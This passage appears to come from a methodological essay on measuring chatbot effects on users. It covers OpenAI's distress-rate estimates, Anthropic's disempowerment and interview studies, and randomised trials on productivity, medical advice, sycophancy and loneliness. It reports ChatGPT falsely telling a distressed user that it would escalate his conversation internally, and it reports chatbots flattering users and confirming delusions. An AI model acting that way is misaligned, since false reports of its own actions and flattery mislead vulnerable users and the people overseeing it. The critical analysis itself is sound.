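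Courts hear from people who were harmed and have no reason to count those who were helped. If ChatGPT talked ten people out of suicide and encouraged an eleventh to attempt it, the ten would have no claim to bring, and their survival would not excuse what ChatGPT wrote to the eleventh. California courts come closest to weighing benefits in one of their tests for defective design, which lets a company defend a feature by proving that its benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI could use this test to argue that ChatGPT's memory or friendly manner helps more people than it hurts. The jury would compare that feature with a safer alternative, but would not have to decide whether people are better off with ChatGPT than without it.

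## Counts from chat logs and surveys of users

A lawsuit reveals one person's conversations, but the developer holds everyone else's too. It can sample conversations at random and count how many contain, for example, a suicidal message. A conversation is equally likely to be sampled whether the user later thanks the developer, sues it or forgets the exchange. Because the developer knows how many conversations it examined, it can also calculate a rate, which it can't do from letters alone.

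### From flagged messages to a rate

Reading messages by hand is too slow for measuring something rare. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a team that read 20,000 random messages would expect to find two. Developers therefore use a classifier, usually another language model, to label the conversations, and people check some of its labels.

The rarer the thing, the more the classifier's mistakes matter. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis. The classifier finds all 100, but it also flags 0.1 per cent of the other messages by mistake, which is about 1,000. It has flagged 1,100 messages in total, so the raw rate is 11 times too high. The developer can correct the rate if it knows the classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged messages that really show signs, and its recall, which is the share of messages with signs that it flags:

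$$\text{true rate}=\text{flagged share}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Here the flagged share is 0.11 per cent, precision is about 9 per cent and recall is 100 per cent, which gives the true rate of 0.01 per cent.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because people can read a few hundred flagged messages and count the genuine ones. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the missed messages are scattered among the unflagged ones. If the classifier missed 50 of the 100 messages, those 50 would be among nearly a million unflagged messages, and someone who read 10,000 of these would more likely than not find none. The developer might then assume that the classifier missed nothing and report half the true rate.

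### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which gives one rate for users active in a given week and another for messages.

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators, including suicidal thoughts) |
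| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives 0.07 per cent of them as 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent as 1.2 million. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", which is also accurate.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each sign, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often the signs appeared in real use. OpenAI calls the results initial estimates that "may change materially" as its methods improve. It also says it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. But it doesn't give the number of conversations it examined, the classifier's precision and recall, or a margin of error, so outsiders can't tell whether the true figure for psychosis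 and mania could be half or twice as large.

The three groups overlap, because a user can be both suicidal and very attached to ChatGPT. Together they make up between 0.15 and 0.37 per cent of weekly users. The yearly total is even less certain. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million.

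OpenAI does not seem to have published newer percentages. Its October 2026 post *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* puts the number of ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion. At the old rates, 1.8 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week, but OpenAI has since replaced the models and gained about 400 million users, and either change could have altered the rates.

OpenAI did release its first figures on teenagers that month. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but any harm from very heavy use would fall on the 2 per cent. If ten million teenagers used ChatGPT, that group could include nearly 200,000 people.

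OpenAI said that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break (凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story), and offered this as a sign that the reminders work. Some of those teenagers would have stopped in that time anyway, and OpenAI would need to know how many to tell whether the reminders made a difference.

### Signs and outcomes

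OpenAI's count of users with signs of psychosis or mania could include a woman whose mania began before she opened ChatGPT, a man whose mania ChatGPT encouraged and a student whom it persuaded to see a doctor. Likewise, the 1.2 million users (0.15 per cent) with signs of suicidal planning may include both people whom ChatGPT pushed towards suicide and people whom it dissuaded. To judge whether 0.15 per cent is high, OpenAI would need to know how many similar people who don't use ChatGPT planned suicide in the same week, but it has no messages from them to classify.

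The log also ends when the user stops typing, so OpenAI's estimates include no outcomes for anyone, good or bad.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a large usage study from September 2025, presents its findings as a view of how the product creates economic value and "personal benefit". People's choice to use ChatGPT is some evidence that they expect it to help, but not evidence that it did. The same limit applies to the message counts in OpenAI's later healthcare report.

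Chat logs are a good way to measure how a chatbot behaves. Once OpenAI has found the conversations with suicidal users, it can calculate the share in which ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent in those about emotional reliance. This is good evidence of improvement by OpenAI's own standards, but the company did not give the rates themselves. For suicidal users, a 65 per cent reduction could be a fall from 10 to 3.5 per cent, which would still leave many thousands of people a week getting bad replies, or a fall from 1 to 0.35 per cent, which would leave a tenth as many.

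The standards also depend partly on judgement. Clinicians who rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. In difficult conversations, they found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. This supports the company's claim of progress, but a better reply does not guarantee that the person who reads it will be better off.

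Dividing the complaints to the FTC by OpenAI's count of users with signs of psychosis would not show how much harm goes unreported, because users who show signs of psychosis are not the same group as users whom ChatGPT harmed. Suppose that 10,000 users show signs of psychosis and 20 of them complain that ChatGPT made them ill. This division gives 0.2 per cent, but the share of harmed users who complained would be half if ChatGPT made 40 people ill and one in 200 if it made 4,000 ill. Similarly, dividing thank-you letters by the number of suicidal users would not show what share of helped users wrote one, because nobody knows how many of those suicidal users ChatGPT helped.

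The real numbers are even less comparable than the invented ones. The complaints come from one country over a year and include billing disputes, while OpenAI's count covers the whole world for a week. A person who followed bad advice about a medicine could also complain without having shown any of the three signs.

### Emotional use and disempowerment in Claude

Anthropic has studied conversations with its chatbot, Claude, using Clio, a tool that groups and summarises chats so that researchers can see patterns without reading individual users' messages. A June 2025 study looked at people who turned to Claude for support, advice or companionship. *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) includes an analysis of how users' sentiment changed over a conversation.

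A change in sentiment during a conversation is closer to an outcome than a message count is, but it does not measure how the user feels afterward. Someone who sounds cheerful in the last message may feel worse by morning. Each conversation also has a small survivorship bias, because a user who closes the window after an upsetting reply never writes the message that would show the reaction. The log also lacks the reaction of a user who gets the help she needed and leaves without saying thank you.

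Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a less obvious harm, "situational disempowerment", in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead authors were at Anthropic when the paper came out. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, a man might let Claude write every message to his girlfriend and later feel that the messages were not from him.

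A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of disempowerment. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. A conversation counts as severe for "reality distortion potential" if, for instance, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.

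About 0.076 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 1,140, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two types were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user.

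The 0.076 per cent and OpenAI's 0.07 per cent for psychosis and mania measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a week, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and would not rate one with a delusional user as severe if Claude responded well. A person with 30 conversations a week also counts up to 30 times in Anthropic's figure and once in OpenAI's.

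Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users wrote "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

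That is likely, but classifier errors could have the opposite effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for distorted beliefs is narrow, from 0.045 to 0.052 per cent, because the sample is very large, but it accounts only for sampling error and not for wrong labels. If Opus 4.5 wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would produce about 750 false cases, slightly more than the roughly 720 it found. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's. On a four-level scale, this is a lenient test, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

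The rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some type of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. If programmers moved to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise without any change in the remaining conversations.

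Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. But users chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers acknowledge that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Repeating the random sample every few months would measure the trend better. In the feedback data, conversations with more potential for disempowerment also got a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a reason to be cautious about ratings.

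The study measures harm but not benefit. If Claude talks a user out of a conspiracy theory, the conversation gets the rating "none", the same as one in which nothing important happened. The results therefore can't show whether Claude distorts more beliefs than it corrects.

Outside researchers can rarely draw samples like this, so they depend on users to donate their logs. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a study of Character.AI users, compared the 237 people who donated their chat histories with those who didn't. Single people had about one and a half times the odds of donating. People who had used the service for longer, disclosed more about themselves or had lower well-being were also more likely to donate. A researcher who judged the service by donated logs alone would therefore see too many users with low well-being. Company records avoid this problem. Anthropic's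 *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot that year in which the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR study Claude usage.

### The 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* acknowledges that its log analysis shows what happens within conversations and not what people do afterwards. To find that out, the company built an interviewer, a version of Claude that asks set questions and adapts its follow-ups to the answers. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI in general. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude then sorted their answers into categories.

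The interviewer asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. Eighty-one per cent said it had. The step was greater productivity for 32 per cent of all participants, help with thinking something through for 17 per cent, and emotional support for 6 per cent. A lawyer in India who had been afraid of maths and Shakespeare since school was learning trigonometry and had read 15 pages of *Hamlet*.

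It is much easier to answer yes to this question than to whether AI has done someone more good than harm. A programmer who finished a project with AI's help in March and lost their job to it in May could truthfully answer yes. Anthropic also points out that the participants were active users who had already found enough value in Claude to keep using it, and that the questions about hopes came before those about worries.

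Anthropic gives no response rate, and the size of the sample can't make up for that. If AI had taken a step towards the hopes of 60 per cent of those invited, and these people were three times as likely as the others to accept the interview, about 82 per cent of participants would say yes, close to the actual result of 81 per cent. If people with complaints were instead more likely to accept, the true share could be higher than 81 per cent.

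The interviews gave people a chance to describe harm, which makes them more balanced than a collection of testimonials. On average, participants raised 2.3 worries. The most common was unreliability, mentioned by 27 per cent, while 11 per cent worried about well-being or dependence and 11 per cent about sycophancy. One person in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult time and lost the friend. People who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it, so users often expressed both gratitude and unease in the same interview.

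Anthropic observes that people described benefits more from experience and harms more from expectation. Emotional support was discussed as a benefit by 16 per cent of participants, most of whom had experienced or witnessed it. Emotional dependence came up in 12 per cent of interviews, but fewer than half of those participants had seen it first-hand. This may mean that the benefits are more common, but the same pattern would appear if people who became dependent had quit, because a study of active users would miss them and include those who only worry about dependence.

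The interviews missed people who had never used Claude and people who had deleted their accounts, who could not receive an invitation. People who had stopped opening Claude probably never saw one. Since March 2026, according to Anthropic, the interviewer has run only on Claude's free and individual paid plans, so those sessions also exclude people who use Claude solely through an employer's account. Anthropic announced a further study of Claude's effects on users' well-being over time, which could come closer to measuring outcomes if it keeps following people after they stop using Claude.

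### Asking the public

A survey of the public can reach people the developer can't. Anthropic (2026) commissioned one from the polling firm YouGov, which questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state and weighted the answers to match the census. The participants had all volunteered for an online panel, but they joined to answer surveys, not because they liked Claude.

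Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried that it would cause job losses, compared with 70 per cent of those who did not use AI at all and 64 per cent of the whole public. A developer that asked only these daily users would have underestimated public worry by 10 percentage points. Non-users' answers don't prove that AI does harm, though, since people may avoid AI because they already fear it.

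The survey also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Among the 56 per cent of Americans who worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, about a fifth expected significant disruption. Among the other 44 per cent, about a third did. Anthropic concludes that dependence is so far mostly something people anticipate. But these fractions imply that about 11 per cent of Americans were worried and expected significant disruption, while about 15 per cent expected it without being worried. Most of those who relied heavily on AI were therefore not worried about this. Their reliance may be harmless, like relying on a washing machine, or they may be slow to notice what they are losing.

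Even this survey has no separate results for former users. Someone who gave up chatbots after a delusion could be counted as a non-user, together with people who have no experience of chatbots to report. Surveys of current users miss former users altogether. These include the Replika study and the survey part of OpenAI's research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which drew on more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Asking the public whether they had ever used a chatbot, when they stopped and why would cost little. It would reach many people who appear in no other source, though not the dead or the very ill.

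### Monitoring conversations

A developer can estimate the rate of distress among its users from a sample of chats, but to help people in danger it has to find each of them quickly. OpenAI was slow to start looking for users in distress. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

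OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. Reviewing one conversation from each of them would take 2,400 reviewers, if each reviewer could assess 100 conversations a day, five days a week. False alarms would increase the number of reviewers needed. Software therefore has to select which conversations people review, and any user it misses is likely to go unnoticed.

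In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who is now suing OpenAI. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so software could have raised the alarm in at least this case. The tools would be useful for monitoring only if they flag ordinary conversations much less often, and we can't tell whether they do from one disastrous log.

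When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review, which Adler calls a false promise. Brooks was sceptical, but when he pressed it, it said that his distress had triggered an internal alert. A more trusting user might have stopped there, believing he had complained, and OpenAI would have received no complaint.

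Outsiders can get around the difficulty of measuring recall by testing monitoring on conversations they create, whose content they know. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's new version for under-18s, which is supposed to alert parents to dangerous chats. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts came.

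OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, that none of them produced a prompt alert, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A dozen accounts are too few to give a reliable rate of missed cases. But if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links an account during a crisis could get no alert for the first few hours.

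## Randomised trials and controlled experiments

Chat logs and surveys can't show how users would have fared without the chatbot, but a randomised trial can estimate this. Researchers recruit a group of people and randomly choose who gets the chatbot, in effect by tossing a coin for each person. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so the people without the chatbot show roughly what would have happened to the others without it. A trial can show that a chatbot made people less lonely on average, but not that it helped any particular person.

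As in an A/B test, researchers also have a list of participants from the start, so they can count those who stop responding. Suppose 200 lonely people join a trial and 100 of them get a chatbot. A month later, 60 people in the chatbot group answer the final survey and 45 say they feel better. In the other group, 90 answer and 54 say they feel better. Among those who answered, 75 per cent of the chatbot group feel better, compared with 60 per cent of the other group. But 40 of the chatbot users did not answer, so the number who feel better could be anywhere from 45 to 85 out of 100, compared with 54 to 64 in the other group. The trial has therefore not shown which group did better, but the researchers know that 40 chatbot users are missing and can telephone them.

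### Programmers who felt faster

Programmers use AI for hours at a time on work they understand well, so their testimonials ought to be unusually reliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' estimates of how much time AI saved them with its measured effect. The researchers, at METR, paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

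The participants listed tasks that needed doing anyway and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI.

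These programmers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw because nobody does the same task twice from scratch. One reason may be that an hour with less typing feels shorter. Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible.

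The trial also shows that random assignment can leave small groups unequal. Tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer in the raw averages, but by chance the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder. The researchers corrected for this using the programmers' own forecasts, which reduced the figure to 19 per cent.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The programmers knew their code very well and the projects averaged more than a million lines, both of which probably made AI less useful. Saving time is also only one kind of benefit. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, and a programmer might sensibly prefer two hours of easy work to an hour and forty minutes of hard work.

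An earlier trial at Google found the opposite effect on speed. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they spent on it by about 21 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. They caution that a result from one task with Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 may not hold elsewhere. The same caution applies to METR's result, which came from early-2025 tools.

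### When enthusiasts refuse to do without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

| Programmers | Time with AI, compared with time without | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
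| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably put others off. Among those who joined, between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

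A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if participants hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 5 per cent of the time on 60 of them and 60 per cent on the other 40, an average saving of 27 per cent. If she keeps those 40 out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5 per cent.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this selection bias, because programmers choose their tasks before the tasks are randomised. It protects the comparison between tasks in the trial, but doesn't account for the tasks or people left out. Some selection also happened after randomisation, because certain programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Selection bias in testimonials usually makes a product look better, but in this trial it made AI look worse, because the people who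 valued AI most were the most likely to be missing.

Nobody knows how large this bias was. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to bound it with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, and estimates a speedup of about 20 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for METR's participants overall. METR could randomly assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. That would stop people from holding back tasks, but it would probably drive away even more enthusiasts.

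Self-reported gains remain much higher. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50 per cent boost in productivity, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. METR's trials don't refute this, since the second tended to miss keen users of the latest tools, like these engineers. But the first trial gives a reason not to rely on self-reported figures, because its participants wrongly believed AI was saving them time.

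### Good answers and bad decisions

Medical advice is harder to test because a patient can get good information from a chatbot and still make a bad decision. The heise online article *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* describes a randomised trial with members of the public, led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine*. According to the article, models such as GPT-4o get near-perfect scores on tests of medical knowledge, but collaboration fails when real people ask them for advice.

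The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbot sometimes gave them misleading or incorrect information. The researchers concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care.

Small losses at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose 70 per cent of patients mention the symptom that matters, the chatbot interprets it correctly in 90 per cent of those cases, and 80 per cent of the patients who get the right advice understand and follow it. Then only about half of all patients follow correct advice from the chatbot, even though it would score 90 per cent in an exam.

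The trial shows that a testimonial like Jason Aten's is a poor guide to what usually happens, though it doesn't contradict his story. Aten had a story to tell because every step worked for him. Someone with the same illness who left out the breathlessness and got advice about flu would have no reason to think that the chatbot had failed.

Doctors can also grade the answers without involving patients. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" to four chatbots in late 2024. Doctors who did not know which chatbot had written each answer rated as problematic between 21.6 per cent (Claude) and 43.2 per cent (Llama) of each chatbot's answers. They rated between 5 and 13 per cent as unsafe, meaning that following the advice could cause harm.

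These are percentages of answers, and the share of patients harmed could be much lower or higher, because parents may ignore bad advice about a fever or misread good advice. Each chatbot also got one short question with no follow-up, whereas a worried parent might go on to mention that the baby is two weeks old. Only one doctor graded the answers to each question, so some ratings may reflect that doctor's own standards. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figures are best read as a record of what users were getting in 2024.

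### A month of ChatGPT

The best-known trial of a chatbot's emotional effects came from a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). News coverage often conflates the project's two parts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of more than 4,000 users and an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, in which a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial.

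The trial's 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned a type of conversation, which could be personal, non-personal or on any topic. This made nine groups, all of which used ChatGPT.

By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could be responsible. The trial can only compare one way of using ChatGPT with another.

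The trial's clearest finding is that design affects how long people use ChatGPT. Participants given the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42 per cent longer than the 4.35 minutes for those using text. The effects on well-being were much smaller. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients for the neutral and engaging voices were −0.04 and −0.03 relative to text, so voice users ended up very slightly less lonely.

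Even this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers adjusted for how long each person spent chatting. Participants chose how long to chat after they were randomly assigned a version, and the assignment influenced their choice. Six minutes a day was typical for someone using the engaging voice, but a person who spent that long with the text version was unusually keen. Comparing the two brings back some of the self-selection that random assignment had removed.

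The finding that attracted most attention was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers had not randomly assigned how much time each participant spent. They did adjust for how lonely people were at the start, which makes it less likely that the heavy users were simply lonelier all along, but this doesn't account for what happened during the month. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week, for example, would probably finish lonelier and might also talk to ChatGPT more, whether it helped him or not.

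Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers concluded from the study that people in very long sessions should get a suggestion to take a break. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company did not act on the idea for months. The critics had a point if the claim was that heavy use causes loneliness. But a reminder is easy to add, and OpenAI could have tested it by showing it to a random half of the people in very long sessions and later asking both halves how they were. In April 2025, about a month after the study came out, the company launched the sycophantic update to GPT-4o partly because users in a properly randomised test had liked it.

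### Flattery, compared with what?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They measured both what users liked and how flattery affected their judgement, and found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

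An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined being the person at fault, and read an AI's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

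After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. The effects were larger with the imaginary conflicts, at about two points and one and a half points respectively. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher for quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use that AI again for similar questions.

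This is direct experimental evidence that people can prefer the version that gives them worse advice, at least if an apology was due. Participants called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about equally often whichever version they had talked to, which suggests many did not notice the flattery.

Tappin objects that the experiments compare a flattering chatbot with a condemning one, and that hardly anyone chooses between those two in real life. Without a flattering chatbot, a man who has quarrelled with his sister might complain to his wife, who may well take his side too. The finding that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did has a similar weakness, because the people were mostly strangers on Reddit and some advice columnists, and friends might be more indulgent than either.

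The objection matters because, with only two groups, nobody can tell which chatbot changed people's minds. The published figures imply that people's average ratings of how right they were came to about 5.2 with the flattering chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. If people who talked to nobody would have scored 4.2, flattery accounts for the whole difference. If they would have scored 5.2, the flattering chatbot had no effect and the critical one made people humbler. A third group that used no chatbot would have helped to settle this.

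However, the objection has less force for a developer, who has to choose between versions of a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' flattering version was realistic, since they checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. But no company would sell their critical version, which was instructed to find its users morally unacceptable. It would be more useful to compare the flattering version with a chatbot that tries to be fair.

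The experiments also measured intentions straight after a conversation, so they don't show whether the half-point drop in willingness to apologise faded by the next morning or ended a friendship. In the live experiment, the researchers had only the participant's side of the story, so some of the participants who ended up more convinced they were in the right may have been correct.

### Trials that found a benefit

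The choice of comparison can make a chatbot look better or worse. Tappin describes a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. Participants had clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, those who used Therabot had improved significantly more on all three than those who didn't. This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any number of testimonials, because people who would have recovered anyway should have been equally common in both groups.

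The people without Therabot were on a waiting list for it. Tappin cites research suggesting that waiting lists may make symptoms worse, perhaps because it is stressful to know about help and not get it. Suppose depression scores start at 20 and fall to 14 with the chatbot, to 16 in people who are left alone, and to 19 in people on a waiting list. The trial would report a benefit of 5 points, although the chatbot group scored only 2 points better than people who were left alone. The university's press release and the news coverage nonetheless suggested that Therabot rivalled human therapists, which the trial could not show because it had no group in human therapy.

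A waiting list is still a fair comparison for some people. Therapists are scarce, and a patient facing a wait of months will want to know whether a chatbot is better than waiting. But depression often returns, so an improvement after four weeks does not show that the patient will be well in a year. A result for a specially adapted chatbot also does not apply to someone who confides in ordinary ChatGPT.

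Tappin describes a series of experiments on general-purpose chatbots and loneliness in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one, participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. GPT-3 and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while YouTube and solitary thought did not. In another, people assigned to talk to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who weren't.

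These results are much more informative because the experiments used several comparison groups rather than one. They suggest that a chatbot relieves loneliness more than YouTube does, but no more than a stranger does. None of the groups spent the time with friends or family, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot is a good substitute for them. Someone could also feel less lonely after 15 minutes with a chatbot but lonelier after a year, if the conversations gradually replace time with other people.

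Tappin notes that the analysis is flawed because the researchers dropped some participants based on answers they gave after the conversation or video. This undermines the fixed list. For example, if a dull video makes lonely people more likely to fail an attention check, removing everyone who fails will make the video group look less lonely than it is.

Chatbots also seem to inform people. In experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, participants who researched the subject with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who did no research, but did no better than those who searched the web. Comparisons with material written by experts have had mixed results. Most of this research used models that are now old, and newer ones might do better.

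### Trials and testimonials side by side

Trials support some of what people write in testimonials. Users say that chatbots relieve their loneliness, and the short experiments found the same effect. The help that students credited to Replika is therefore possible, but the experiments provide no evidence about the larger claim that it prevented suicides. Both testimonials and trials also show that people like chatbots that take their side.

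Testimonials and trials clash when someone has to judge what would have happened without AI. The programmers in METR's trial knew what they had done and roughly how long it had taken, but were wrong about whether AI had made them faster. A user who says "I felt calmer after we talked" is reporting something she can observe. If she says "I would have been awake all night without it", she is making the kind of estimate the programmers got wrong, though she may have better grounds for it if she has had many such nights.

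A trial and a testimonial can also differ without either being wrong. If a chatbot gives excellent advice to one patient in ten and useless advice to the rest, a trial may show only a small average benefit, or none distinguishable from chance, even though the patients who got excellent advice have good reason to be grateful.

### Why a short trial misses rare harm

As with drugs, a trial may be too small to include any cases of a rare harm. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a trial with no cases can rule out risks above that level with 95 per cent confidence. For 981 people, the limit is about one in 327. A risk at that limit would still produce about 3 million cases among a billion users.

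Detecting an increase in something that also happens without chatbots takes far more people. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the risks with and without the chatbot. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect that a chatbot doubles the risk of going to hospital with psychosis from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. No university could easily run a trial that big. A company with a billion users could, by comparing two versions of its chatbot, but it would have to find out who went to hospital.

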